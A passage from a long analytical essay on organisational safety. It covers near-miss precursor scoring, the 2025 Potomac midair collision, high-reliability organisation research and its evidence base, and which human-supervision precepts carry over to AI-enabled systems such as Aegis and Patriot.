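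The term "near miss" is much looser. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, an article on the history of nuclear safety, applies it to any internal problem that increases the risk of core damage enough for the regulator to send an inspection team.

To see how the scoring works, suppose three barriers stand between a routine hazard and an accident. The first fails 1 time in 10, the second 1 in 50 and the third 1 in 20.

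| Barriers known to have failed | Calculation for the rest | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/20 | 0.01% |
| First | 1/50 × 1/20 | 0.1% |
| First and second | 1/20 | 5% |

An event that gets past the first two barriers therefore deserves as much attention as fifty events that get past only the first. If the possible accidents differ in severity, analysts can multiply each event's chance of becoming an accident by the number of people who might have died.

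The method also works for a fault found before it causes any trouble. Suppose an inspection shows that the second barrier has been out of order for six months, and the hazard arises once a month. Each time the hazard arose, the chance of an accident was 1/10 × 1/20, or 0.5%. Over six months this adds up to about 3%, although nothing happened that anyone would have reported as a near-miss.

These calculations assume that the barriers fail independently. If the same tired crew is responsible for all three, the third might fail half the time when the other two have failed. The chance of an accident in the last row of the table would then be 50% instead of 5%. A chance escape is also a poor barrier to include in the calculation. If two aircraft missed each other only because one happened to be a few seconds late, the score should depend on how often they would arrive together.

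Most organisations lack the nuclear industry's detailed models and equipment records, but they can still list which barriers failed, which remained and roughly how reliable the remaining ones were. This is enough to distinguish an event with several good barriers left from one with a single doubtful barrier.

Many safety programmes have relied on a much simpler idea. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. People often took this to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent serious ones in proportion. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that Heinrich's original records are not available to check, and that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones, as the Texas City explosion did. Heinrich's idea is more defensible when small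 and large events share a cause, as close encounters and midair collisions often do.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk flying down the Potomac on Helicopter Route 4 hit PSA Airlines flight 5342, which was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. The helicopter route passed close to the runway's approach path. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the accident the deadliest in US aviation since November 2001. The probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review helicopter routes and available data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk.

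Several systems contained signs of the danger. The figures below come from the NTSB's final report, with monthly averages converted to yearly ones. They cover different periods and areas, and some count the same events.

| Source | Period | What it counted near the airport | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | 2020–2024 | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 18 |
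| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | The same | 8 |
| ASRS public database | 1988–2024 | The same | 0.9 |
| Airline flight recorders | 2021–2024 | TCAS instructions to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 20 |
| Radar, Routes 1 and 4 | 2018–2025 | Airplanes and helicopters within 500 feet | 67 |
| Radar, commercial flights | 2021–2024 | Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 4,700 |

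There may have been more encounters in 2024. CBS News counted 99 within 500 feet that year (*Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows*, 2025).

The written reports explained some of what the radar had recorded. Pilots complained that controllers had not told them about helicopters. Controllers said it was difficult to handle helicopters and airplanes from one position, as a single controller was doing on the night of the collision. Others reported helicopters flying too high. Radar data later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the relevant part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit there at least once.

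The April 2024 report would probably have scored highly as a precursor. The airliner's crew had not seen the helicopter and the controller had not warned them, so TCAS was the crew's last safeguard, although the helicopter's pilots may have been watching the airliner. But TCAS does not issue climb or descend instructions below 900 feet, because near the ground they are more likely to be false alarms or dangerous. Flight 5342 was below that height, so its crew could not get the kind of instruction that the April 2024 crew had received.

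This gap also made the airport look safer in the statistics. From 2020 to 2025, aircraft near Reagan National received 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, but this measure left out encounters on the lowest part of the approach. TCAS still gives simpler traffic alerts at lower heights, though about half the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them for later analysis.

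Each organisation also saw only some of the data. PSA reviewed its pilots' reports and its TCAS records, but had no access to the radar data and did not identify an increased risk of collision with helicopters. The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Defense Department policy required one, but an Army official testified that nobody had funded it. The battalion's pilots had filed no hazard reports about the helicopter routes. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026), who led the investigators' work on safety data, lists limited participation in voluntary reporting among the Army's problems, so the lack of reports did not show that the battalion's pilots had avoided close encounters.

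The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, could use most of the sources. One of its systems automatically scored the collision risk of encounters by how close two aircraft were, how close they were likely to get and how fast they were closing. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it sent 874 encounters around the airport to reviewers, but the scores were useful only for choosing which events to review. The reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period.

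Local controllers had recognised the danger much earlier. After an airliner and a military helicopter nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group at the tower proposed moving or closing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The group made more proposals in later years, but its members recalled getting little explanation of why managers did not adopt them. It also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used "hotspot" for hazards on the ground and the chart's specification did not include such markings.

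The controllers had meanwhile found ways to cope with heavy traffic. They often relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners, and sent some arrivals to runway 33 to create more space. The tower's operations manager described a routine attitude of "making it work". In 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to record when and why they gave one controller both the helicopter and airplane positions. The NTSB thought this made supervisors less likely to consider the risks. It also left no record of how often they combined the positions.

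The evidence on just culture was mixed. Tower controllers said they were comfortable using their voluntary reporting scheme, and they had filed about 40 reports a year. Elsewhere in the organisation, some staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One air traffic safety specialist would not speak to investigators until after retiring, and then described events that people had failed to report. After the accident, the FAA reassigned the tower's managers, which the NTSB considered hard to reconcile with a positive safety culture.

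Hindsight makes some of these signs look clearer than they were. The radar counts came mostly from analyses done after the collision, and Price notes that early and later estimates conflicted. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so the total could be 67 or 4,700 a year depending on the distance chosen. Many encounters may also have been within the rules because a pilot had the other aircraft in sight. These are good reasons not to treat every radar count as a missed warning, but they do not explain why the FAA left the route in place. The controllers had identified the location and proposed a remedy years before anyone was killed.

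The airline study's two conditions were also met. Midair collisions were a recognised category, and everyone knew they could be deadly. The findings from Washington suggest that meeting these conditions is not enough when the people who recognise a problem cannot fix it and those who could are focused on something else.

### From a report to a verified fix

The ASRS, precursor scoring and the failures at Washington together suggest the following procedure. An organisation can handle minor reports in batches but should take each serious report through every step.

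1. Make reporting quick. A short form can ask what happened, which safeguards failed and what prevented an accident. Staff should know beforehand what protection they have and when it does not apply.

2. Screen new reports promptly. If the same thing could happen on the next shift, warn the people at risk before finishing the analysis.

3. Contact everyone involved while they remember the event and the recordings still exist. Helicopter operators near Washington were largely unaware that their aircraft had set off TCAS alerts in airliners. One of them changed its procedures when it found out.

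4. Search both reports and automatic records for similar events, using a fixed written definition. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them.

5. Estimate how likely the event was to become an accident, given the barriers that remained. Write the summary so that readers can see what almost happened. Reviewers should consider this separately from whether anyone broke a rule.

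6. Give the decision to someone with the authority to make the change, and set a deadline. If that person refuses, they should explain why in writing and say who accepts the risk. The people who proposed the change should be able to appeal to someone more senior.

7. Make the change and check its effect with a measure chosen in advance. Suppose the FAA had moved Route 4 to prevent encounters within 500 feet, which had been happening about 5.6 times a month. If the move had made no difference, there would have been only a 0.4% chance of a month without one, assuming that encounters happen independently. Pilots' reports of close calls came in about 1.5 times a month, so there would have been a 22% chance of a month without any even if nothing had changed. The radar data would therefore give a much faster answer. Someone should also check that the helicopters are not getting too close to aircraft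 somewhere else.

8. Tell the person who reported the problem what happened. Research cited by the NTSB found that pilots often fail to report because it takes effort, because they fear the consequences or because they do not believe it will make any difference. A short reply that explains what changed, or why nothing did, gives them a reason to report the next one.

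## Whether organisations that follow the precepts are safer

Single cases can show how a precept works or fails, but not whether organisations that follow the precepts have fewer accidents. Two aircraft collided at Reagan National even though controllers there had reported close calls for years. The *Enterprise* had an excellent record, although its crews kept no count of corrected engine settings. Researchers have argued about the broader question since the 1980s, starting with whether accidents in some systems are preventable at all.

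### Normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a small fault and operators' misunderstanding of the reactor's condition quickly led to a crisis. He argued that small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before people have time to understand it. Perrow called such accidents "normal accidents" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

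Backup equipment may not help, since it adds complexity and encourages people to take risks. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, called the nuclear industry's improvements to training, equipment and design useful but minor. If he was right, the precepts can still prevent accidents caused by drift or neglected checks, but other accidents will happen however carefully people follow the precepts.

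*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) compared Perrow's theory with the accident record. Perrow had charted whole industries by complexity and coupling, with nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner. Yet there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, and airliners rarely crashed. He rated manufacturing as simple and loosely coupled, although that category includes refineries and chemical plants, many of which have had high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems loosely coupled because they had few accidents, which would make the argument circular.

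Leveson and colleagues also thought the Berkeley group's counterexamples failed. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Its good record therefore does not show that people can run a tightly coupled system safely. Engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system, so an accident may be hard to avoid in one design and easy to avoid in another from the same industry.

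### Close calls with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a harder test in the history of American nuclear weapons, where everyone had an overwhelming reason to avoid an accident and the record looked perfect. In formerly classified archives, Sagan found a series of close calls that the public had never heard about.

In his summary, Sagan gives three reasons why the weapons were less safe than they seemed. Extra safety devices often shared hidden weaknesses, and a failure in one system could quickly bring down others. The people involved also had their own interests to protect, which limited what their organisations learned from near-accidents. Sagan found political manoeuvring and even cover-ups. This is a serious problem for the precept on near-misses, because people may most want to hide the worst events.

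Leveson and colleagues point out that a reader can take each close call in this history as proof of luck or as proof that the defences worked. Scoring the events by how many barriers remained, as American nuclear regulators do for power plants, would help to distinguish the two. But this would require reliable estimates of how often each barrier fails, and the data would omit any near-accident that someone covered up. Sagan's evidence is stronger on how organisations fail to learn than on how likely an accidental explosion was.

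Sagan presented the two schools as rivals, calling one pessimistic and the other optimistic. Todd La Porte of the Berkeley group rejected this and described its work as a follow-up to Perrow's. According to Bourrier, Perrow disagreed and accused the researchers of "going native", or growing too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. This was a real risk because the group depended on its hosts' trust. But Perrow and Sagan relied largely on documents written after something had gone wrong, which contain little about the days when the same people prevented trouble.

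In fieldwork at four nuclear power plants, including Diablo Canyon, Bourrier found that workers at some plants often departed from the rules informally, while those at others rarely did. Bourrier traced the difference to how each plant organised its work. Comparing similar plants in this way could show whether particular practices go with fewer accidents, if researchers also had enough accidents or precursors to count.

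### Reliability and safety

Another objection is that HRO research measures reliability rather than safety. Leveson and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can have one without the other, since it may reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, or be safe because it never starts up.

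The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though every component worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which its engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, so the lander fell to the surface. Checking each component against its specification would not have revealed the danger, which came from how the components interacted, as it did among the military units in the Black Hawk shootdown.

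Letting the person closest to a problem decide works well only when that person has the necessary information or one choice is almost always safe. A junior sailor can safely stop a landing on an aircraft carrier because the aircraft can usually fly around again in a nearly empty sky. However, a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly toward an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot cannot see the whole situation, so the airport has to plan its runways and procedures to leave a safe way out.

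HRO researchers have a partial answer, because they use "reliability" more broadly than engineers do. Schulman (2004), in *General attributes of safe organisations*, argues that these organisations are driven more by a dread of misunderstanding or misspecifying something than by valuing safety as such. An organisation with that attitude might well have questioned the lander's software. Schulman also describes two models of high reliability, one focused on ruling out certain events altogether and the other on resilience. They suit different kinds of work, so a hospital that copies a nuclear plant may be copying the wrong model.

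The original cases also had unusual advantages. La Porte and Paula Consolini described organisations that had stable processes and knew almost everything technical about their work. Air traffic control had changed little in 30 years when Leveson and colleagues wrote, partly because attempts to modernise it had failed. The researchers studied the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather without serious consequences. A company that has to launch new products against a deadline may benefit less from the same practices, or find them much harder to maintain.

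### Choosing cases by their results

Roberts acknowledges that most HRO research still chooses cases for their good results, as the Berkeley group did. Researchers call this selecting on the dependent variable. It is reasonable for finding practices worth studying, but it is a poor test of whether those practices work.

Suppose that 20 of 200 hazardous plants have a serious accident within ten years. A researcher visits the other 180 and finds that 144 of them, or 80%, hold a daily safety briefing. This finding alone doesn't show that the briefing prevents accidents, because it may be just as common at the plants that had them. If 16 of those 20 plants also held the briefing, the share is 80% in both groups, and the briefing made no visible difference.

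Luck creates a similar problem. If 100 identical organisations each had a 5% chance of a serious accident every year, about 36 of them would have had none after 20 years. Anyone who studied a few of those 36 would find habits to admire, although those organisations were no safer than the rest. Similarly, books about disasters find faults in organisations that may have been no less safe than those that avoided accidents.

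Roberts also accepts that, by studying only parts of organisations, the group may have solved "the wrong problem precisely". A well-run unit can be part of an unsafe system. At Washington the danger came from how the Army, the airlines and the FAA worked together, and a study of any one of them might have missed it. Roberts wants more research on organisations that help others to fail, citing BP and the Deepwater Horizon rig.

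A more basic difficulty is how to define a high reliability organisation (HRO). In *The Problem of Defining High Reliability Organisations* (2007), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticised both the original research and later attempts to identify HROs. Roberts points to Rochlin's six criteria in reply, but an organisation could meet all six and still have accidents. If researchers instead define an HRO by its good record, HROs are safe by definition, and managers can learn nothing from the claim that they are safe.

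### Nursing units

Hospitals offer a better test because they have many similar units, have frequent errors and adopted HRO ideas deliberately. In 1999 the American Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* drew attention to deaths from preventable errors, and hospitals began to borrow from aviation and nuclear power.

*The Safety Organizing Scale* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007) uses nine statements based on the five principles to measure how far nurses work in this way. One is "We talk about mistakes and ways to learn from them". Nurses rate each statement from 1 to 7, and a unit's score is the average of its nurses' ratings. The researchers surveyed 1,685 nurses on 125 units in 13 American hospitals. Among the 94 units that supplied outcome data, those with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months.

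A second analysis, *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007), gives the size of the effect on medication errors. It used survey answers from 1,033 nurses and 78 managers on 78 units in 10 hospitals. The survey took place in the same months and the same Catholic hospital system as the first analysis, so the two results do not independently confirm each other.

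After allowing for unit size, staffing and other differences, units that scored one point higher reported about 29% fewer errors, though the true figure could plausibly be from 8% to 46%. Few units differed by a whole point. A more typical difference of 0.35 points corresponds to about 11% fewer reported errors, or between one and two fewer than the average of 12 in six months. This reduction would be worthwhile if the higher score caused it.

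The link was stronger where nurses trusted their manager or where most patients were on care pathways, which are standard plans for treating a condition. High-scoring units that used pathways extensively reported about three fewer errors than those that used them less. This fits the carriers, which combined close attention to surprises with a great deal of routine.

The main weakness is that the hospitals counted only reported errors. Earlier research had found that reporting systems caught only 5% to 15% of medication errors. If two units make the same number of errors, but nurses on one report 10% of them and nurses on the other report 9%, the second unit will appear 10% safer, a gap almost as large as the typical difference between units.

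Willingness to report appears to have affected the counts. With other factors held constant, units that rated their manager one point higher for trust reported about 22% more errors. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety*, a systematic review, reports that this association appeared where safety scores were low but not where they were high. Vogus and Sutcliffe interpret this as trust strengthening the benefit of good habits. It could also mean that nurses who trust their manager report more of their errors, which would show most on units that make many.

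Vogus and Sutcliffe give good reasons to doubt that differences in reporting fully explain why units with higher scores reported fewer errors. Managers rated quality of care lower in units that reported more errors. Higher scores also went with fewer falls, which are harder to overlook than wrong doses. Nurses who discuss mistakes openly would probably report more of them, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

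Even so, the researchers only observed these units, measuring habits once and errors later. A unit might have both good habits and few errors for some other reason, such as experienced doctors, and nurses on a unit with few errors may rate their own habits more highly as a result. Only about half the nurses replied, although the researchers found no sign that this had distorted the results.

### What the reviews add

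Other studies measure safety culture or safety climate, meaning what staff believe about safety and how their managers treat it. These concepts only partly overlap with the HRO principles. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute-care hospitals*, another systematic review, covers six studies of medication errors, four of which found fewer errors where attitudes were more positive. Three of those four relied on nurses' own accounts of errors, so nurses with a generally positive outlook might have rated both the hospital and the error rate favourably. Of the two studies that used incident records, only one found the link.

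Some researchers have used outcomes that are harder to miss, such as deaths and length of stay. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, a scoping review, includes a 2010 study by Huang and colleagues of 30 intensive care units with 65,978 patients. Units whose staff rated management more highly had lower death rates, and units with a better safety climate had shorter stays. The questionnaire measured six aspects of culture, so there were 12 possible links with the two outcomes, and one or two could easily appear by chance. After a strict correction for 12 comparisons, the link with length of stay is still statistically significant by the usual standard, but the link with deaths falls just short. The reviewers rated the study's quality as fair.

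The same review describes a 2006 study by Hofmann and Mark of 81 units in 42 hospitals, in which a better safety climate predicted fewer medication errors and urinary tract infections. A coordinator gathered the figures over three months. Together, these results make it likely that well-run units have fewer errors, but they are much weaker evidence that a hospital can reduce errors by adopting a programme.

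### Programmes across whole hospitals

Some hospital groups report large improvements after such programmes. Genesis Health System, which runs five hospitals in the American Midwest, reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over eight or nine years. It defined a serious safety event as a departure from the standard of care that reaches a patient and causes more than minor, temporary harm.

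That result is very impressive if it reflects what happened to patients, but it depends on reviewers' judgments about whether each injury followed a departure from the standard of care. If reviewers decide that 20 of 40 injuries did so one year and only 10 of 40 did a few years later, the number of recorded events halves while just as many patients are hurt. This can happen even when reviewers are honest, especially if everyone is hoping to reach zero.

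A fall in harm over many years may also have little to do with the programme. If harm were declining by 3% a year in every hospital, it would fall by about 24% in nine years without any programme. Hospitals tend to start a programme after a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Only a comparison with similar hospitals over the same period can separate these changes from the programme's effect.

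Programmes usually introduce several changes at once, such as training, daily meetings, new reporting rules and closer attention from senior managers. SHP's *Great expectations*, an article in a British safety magazine, notes that some organisations put basic safety management in place while adopting HRO principles, and asks why they did not already have it. In those organisations, much of the benefit may come from the basic safety management.

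Hospitals may also be a poor guide to other industries. Bourrier doubts that health care is an HRO or ever will be, because a hospital works so differently from a nuclear plant or an airline. Doctors must often choose between the risk of treating a patient and the risk of not treating them, whereas a refinery can usually shut a unit down. The success or failure of a programme in a hospital would therefore not settle whether the same practices work in a control room.

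### Single practices, the whole set and the label

Researchers are most likely to succeed when they test a single practice, because they can say exactly what changed and measure an outcome closely linked to the change. Continental tested its error training this way, although without a comparison airline. Even a proper trial of that training would not show whether the other precepts improve safety.

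The nursing studies come closest to testing the whole set of principles, but they cannot show which ones matter. Answers to the nine statements were so closely related that Vogus and Sutcliffe treated them as a single quality. The statements also match the four precepts unevenly, so the comparison below is an interpretation.

| Precept | Closest statements on the scale | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate drift | Two on discussing what might go wrong | Nothing on how practice has moved from its original standard |
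| Treat assumptions about supervision as provisional | One on discussing other ways of working | Nothing on whether checks still work |
| Monitor work as people do it | Two on knowing colleagues' skills | Nothing on observing the work |
| Learn from near-misses | Two on discussing errors | Nothing on whether anyone fixed the cause |

A unit could therefore score well without following most of the procedures for these precepts. The evidence mainly supports talking openly about errors and risks and using colleagues' expertise. Support for the other precepts is mostly indirect and comes from accidents in which people failed to follow them.

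The five principles are also hard to test because they are so general. In *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*, Soule draws on decades of work with naval propulsion plants and nuclear maintenance. Soule considers the principles sound but too terse to put into practice, and thinks they leave out how people become reliable and what managers have to do. Two hospitals could both claim to be preoccupied with failure and have almost nothing else in common, so if only one improved, nobody would know what had been tested.

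The HRO label itself has no such evidence behind it. Bourrier describes it as a marketing label that companies want partly for their public image. It may even do harm. Weick warned that an organisation that believes it has earned the label may move on to other things. Hopkins is similarly sceptical of campaigns to change the "hearts and minds" of front-line workers. Hopkins argues that oil and gas companies that rely on these campaigns will never become HROs, because their leaders first have to identify and eliminate the obvious warning signs of a catastrophe.

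### A stronger test

A hospital system could learn much more by introducing a programme in stages. Suppose it has 24 hospitals and starts the programme in four of them every six months, in random order. Each month, researchers can compare the hospitals that have started with those still waiting. A national trend would affect both groups, and the random order keeps the keenest hospitals from choosing to go first. Every hospital eventually gets the programme, which makes managers more likely to agree. The US veterans' health system, which has more than a hundred hospitals and its own high-reliability programme, is large enough for such a test.

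Someone outside the hospitals should count the harm, perhaps by having trained reviewers read a random sample of patient records without knowing which hospitals had started the programme. The researchers should track staff reports separately, because a successful programme may well increase them. They should also publish the contents of the programme and the main outcome measure in advance, and check whether daily work has changed. To find out which parts matter, they could give some hospitals only one practice, such as following up near-misses, and others the full set.

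If 10% of patients suffer harm and the programme reduces this to 8%, a simple comparison would need about 3,200 records in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The real number would be considerably higher, because patients in the same hospital share staff and equipment, so their results tend to be similar.

The industries where HRO research began cannot test their accident rates this way. If a plant has a serious accident once in 1,000 years and the precepts halve that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation in each group to have the same chance of detecting the change. With 200 plants in each group, the trial would take 235 years. Counting precursors is more practical. If each plant has one every ten years and the precepts halve that rate, the trial would need about 470 years of operation in each group, or a little over nine years with 50 plants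 in each. A fall in precursors would predict fewer accidents only if the two have the same causes. Frequent events can become less common while a serious accident becomes more likely, as happened with injuries at Texas City.

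## Which precepts carry over to AI-enabled systems

When an AI-enabled system takes over part of a dangerous job, its supervisors need to know which of the precepts for supervising people still apply. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities*, the July 2026 preprint that distinguishes three periods of assurance, addresses this question. AI-enabled systems are harder to assure by traditional methods because they can behave probabilistically, depend heavily on data, adapt to new conditions and be hard to explain.

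The preprint draws on established frameworks from each period, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards agency NIST. It maps its 20 precepts across four quadrants of assurance activities, responsibilities and critical questions, and organises them in a "Dual Assurance Spiral for AI-Enabled Capabilities". Engineers generally use "spiral" for a process that repeats the same steps as a system develops. The preprint treats good governance as the foundation for auditing, training, validation and monitoring.

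The paper's most interesting claim is that some precepts for supervising people can be applied to AI-enabled systems more directly than by going through software assurance. This may help explain why practitioners worry that accountability and human oversight erode when AI is used in safety-critical work. For example, an organisation might give an officer's job to an AI component and then manage the component as ordinary software, without deciding who is now accountable for its mistakes.

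Human-human precepts about judgement and responsibility plausibly carry over to AI-enabled systems. Conventional software assurance depends on a specification and on knowing how the code works. A machine-learned component has no line of code for telling a fighter from an airliner, so supervisors have to judge it mainly by its performance, as they would a new officer. But it also needs version control and fresh tests after every change, which come from software assurance.

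The preprint tested its mapping in a face-validity workshop, where experienced assurance practitioners judged whether it looked right. They found gaps in data governance, explainability and human-autonomy teaming (how people and automated systems share work). Experts are good at noticing what is missing, so these gaps are probably real. Their approval of the rest of the mapping would be much weaker evidence. If all 12 practitioners in a workshop approved a precept, one could be 95% confident that at least 78% of similar practitioners would too, but this would not show that the precept prevents accidents. A stronger test would give several teams the same system with planted faults, have half of the teams use the precepts, and compare how many faults each group found.

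### Two ways to organise people and AI

Dietterich (2018) applied research on high-reliability organisations (HROs) to AI before the preprint did. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* argued that in high-risk work, people and AI together must function as an HRO, and drew three lessons from the research.

The first is to design AI systems that help the whole team follow the five HRO principles. These systems should monitor themselves, the people and the surroundings for anomalies and near-misses, and combine several different models so that one model's error is less likely to decide the outcome. People should be able to predict what the systems will do, and the systems should pass problems to the person best able to handle them.

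The second lesson is to keep AI out of settings where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. At 15 public events, South Wales Police used face recognition to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it produced 2,451 false alarms. About 91% of its alarms were wrong, an average of roughly 163 per event. Dietterich thought a police force could cope by having people check every alarm and by keeping its list of wanted people accurate. An officer whose body camera ran the same software would have no time for such checks when facing someone believed to be armed.

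Finally, Dietterich wanted AI systems to watch the human team for problems such as complacency and overconfidence, and to have the power to halt operations. This would give a machine the same authority as the junior sailor on a carrier's deck, and the result could be disastrous if the machine switched off an air defence system during a missile attack.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI", and consider it intractable to align an opaque model well enough to rely on it. In their view, engineers should treat the model as an untrusted black box and check its output from outside while it runs. The checker, or guard, should ideally be conventional software that engineers can assure because they know how it works. For example, an AI system might plan a robot arm's movements while a simple program blocks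 any movement into an area where people stand.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards are harder to build for perception. Conventional software cannot easily recognise a pedestrian, so the guard may need AI of its own. They want it to be different from the main system and demonstrably more reliable. But two models trained on similar data may miss the same pedestrians, just as two human checkers with the same training can miss the same faults. Many tasks given to large language models are even harder to guard, because nobody can specify exactly what counts as a correct answer.

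The two approaches can work together. A guard is better where a simple rule can separate safe from unsafe actions, and the habits of an HRO matter most where no such rule exists. Air defence often has no such rule, since crews may have about a minute to decide whether a radar track is a missile or a friendly aircraft.

### The *Vincennes* and Aegis

American forces have used highly automated air defences for decades. The systems in the accidents below used conventional automation rather than modern machine learning, so the accidents are better evidence about the people supervising such systems than about AI itself.

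On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward the ship, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces part of the error to the design of the Aegis system. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s. Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number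 would then have received the American aircraft's altitude.

*Machine Failing* argues that HRO research starts too late, because it studies how organisations operate a system after others have made the main design decisions. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. The four precepts have the same weakness, since a crew that follows all of them may still be unable to supervise a system whose display does not show what they need to know.

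Dietterich, citing Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, writes that the Navy adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers after the shootdown. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a Navy approach that favours human decisions. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a radar track, and they can identify it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

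Kahn and colleagues present the *Vincennes* as proof that even people trained to be sceptical of a system can misread it under stress. But the training manual they quote dates from 1991, after the incident, so it cannot show how the Navy had trained that crew. The manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft could fail. It also required crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it had not given the correct response. Under that rule, a crew that doubted the equipment could still have shot down an airliner. Neither account compares error rates before and after the reforms, so it is unclear how much the reforms helped.

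### The Patriot shootdowns

The Army's Patriot missile system has much the same automatic functions as Aegis. A person must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off since the 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army came to rely on the system's automatic mode. The mode came from Safeguard, which was designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot operated lower down, where friendly aircraft also flew. When Patriot entered service in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, they needed it because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system, and then cut its crews' training and experience. By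 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, automatic mode was the default in official guidance.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The equipment that should have recognised the aircraft as friendly failed. The operator had about a minute to decide and accepted the system's classification, and the Patriot missile killed both of the Tornado's crew members.

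Commanders then put the launchers on standby so they could check again before firing. A little over a week later, the radar falsely showed a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire as soon as they were ready. The missile they fired hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

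Hawley counts these as two of 11 engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing* counts three of 12, because it includes an American F-16 that destroyed a Patriot radar after the radar locked on to it. Either share is alarming, but the risk to any one flight was small. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, from the American think tank CNAS, notes that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among 60 Patriot batteries.

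The Army later asked Hawley's laboratory to find out what had gone wrong. Crews had learned to trust the system without question, and their training had emphasised rote drills over judgement. The Army then accepted that Patriot could be wrong, taught crews to question its identifications, and added more oversight of decisions to fire. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. As of 2017, similar errors still occurred when tests of new software departed from the script. Hawley concluded that Patriot units were not HROs, and that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

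### Drift after an update

The change in Patriot's guidance, from forbidding automatic mode to making it the default, is a familiar kind of drift. There was a good reason to use the mode against ballistic missiles, but the Army did not adequately reconsider the danger to friendly aircraft. An organisation that uses AI should still anticipate drift in how its people rely on the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) includes drift toward failure among the lessons of earlier disasters that AI developers have yet to learn.

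The AI component can change much faster than a crew's habits, because one update may alter every copy overnight. The old version's record is then weak evidence of how the new one will perform. If the old version made 10,000 decisions without a serious error, its error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If the new version has made only 100 decisions without a serious error, its rate is probably below about 3 in 100.

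The errors can also change while the error rate stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each make 100 errors in the same 10,000 test cases, but the new version has corrected 60 of the old errors and introduced 60 others. The crew may have learned to watch for the old errors but will have no experience of the new ones.

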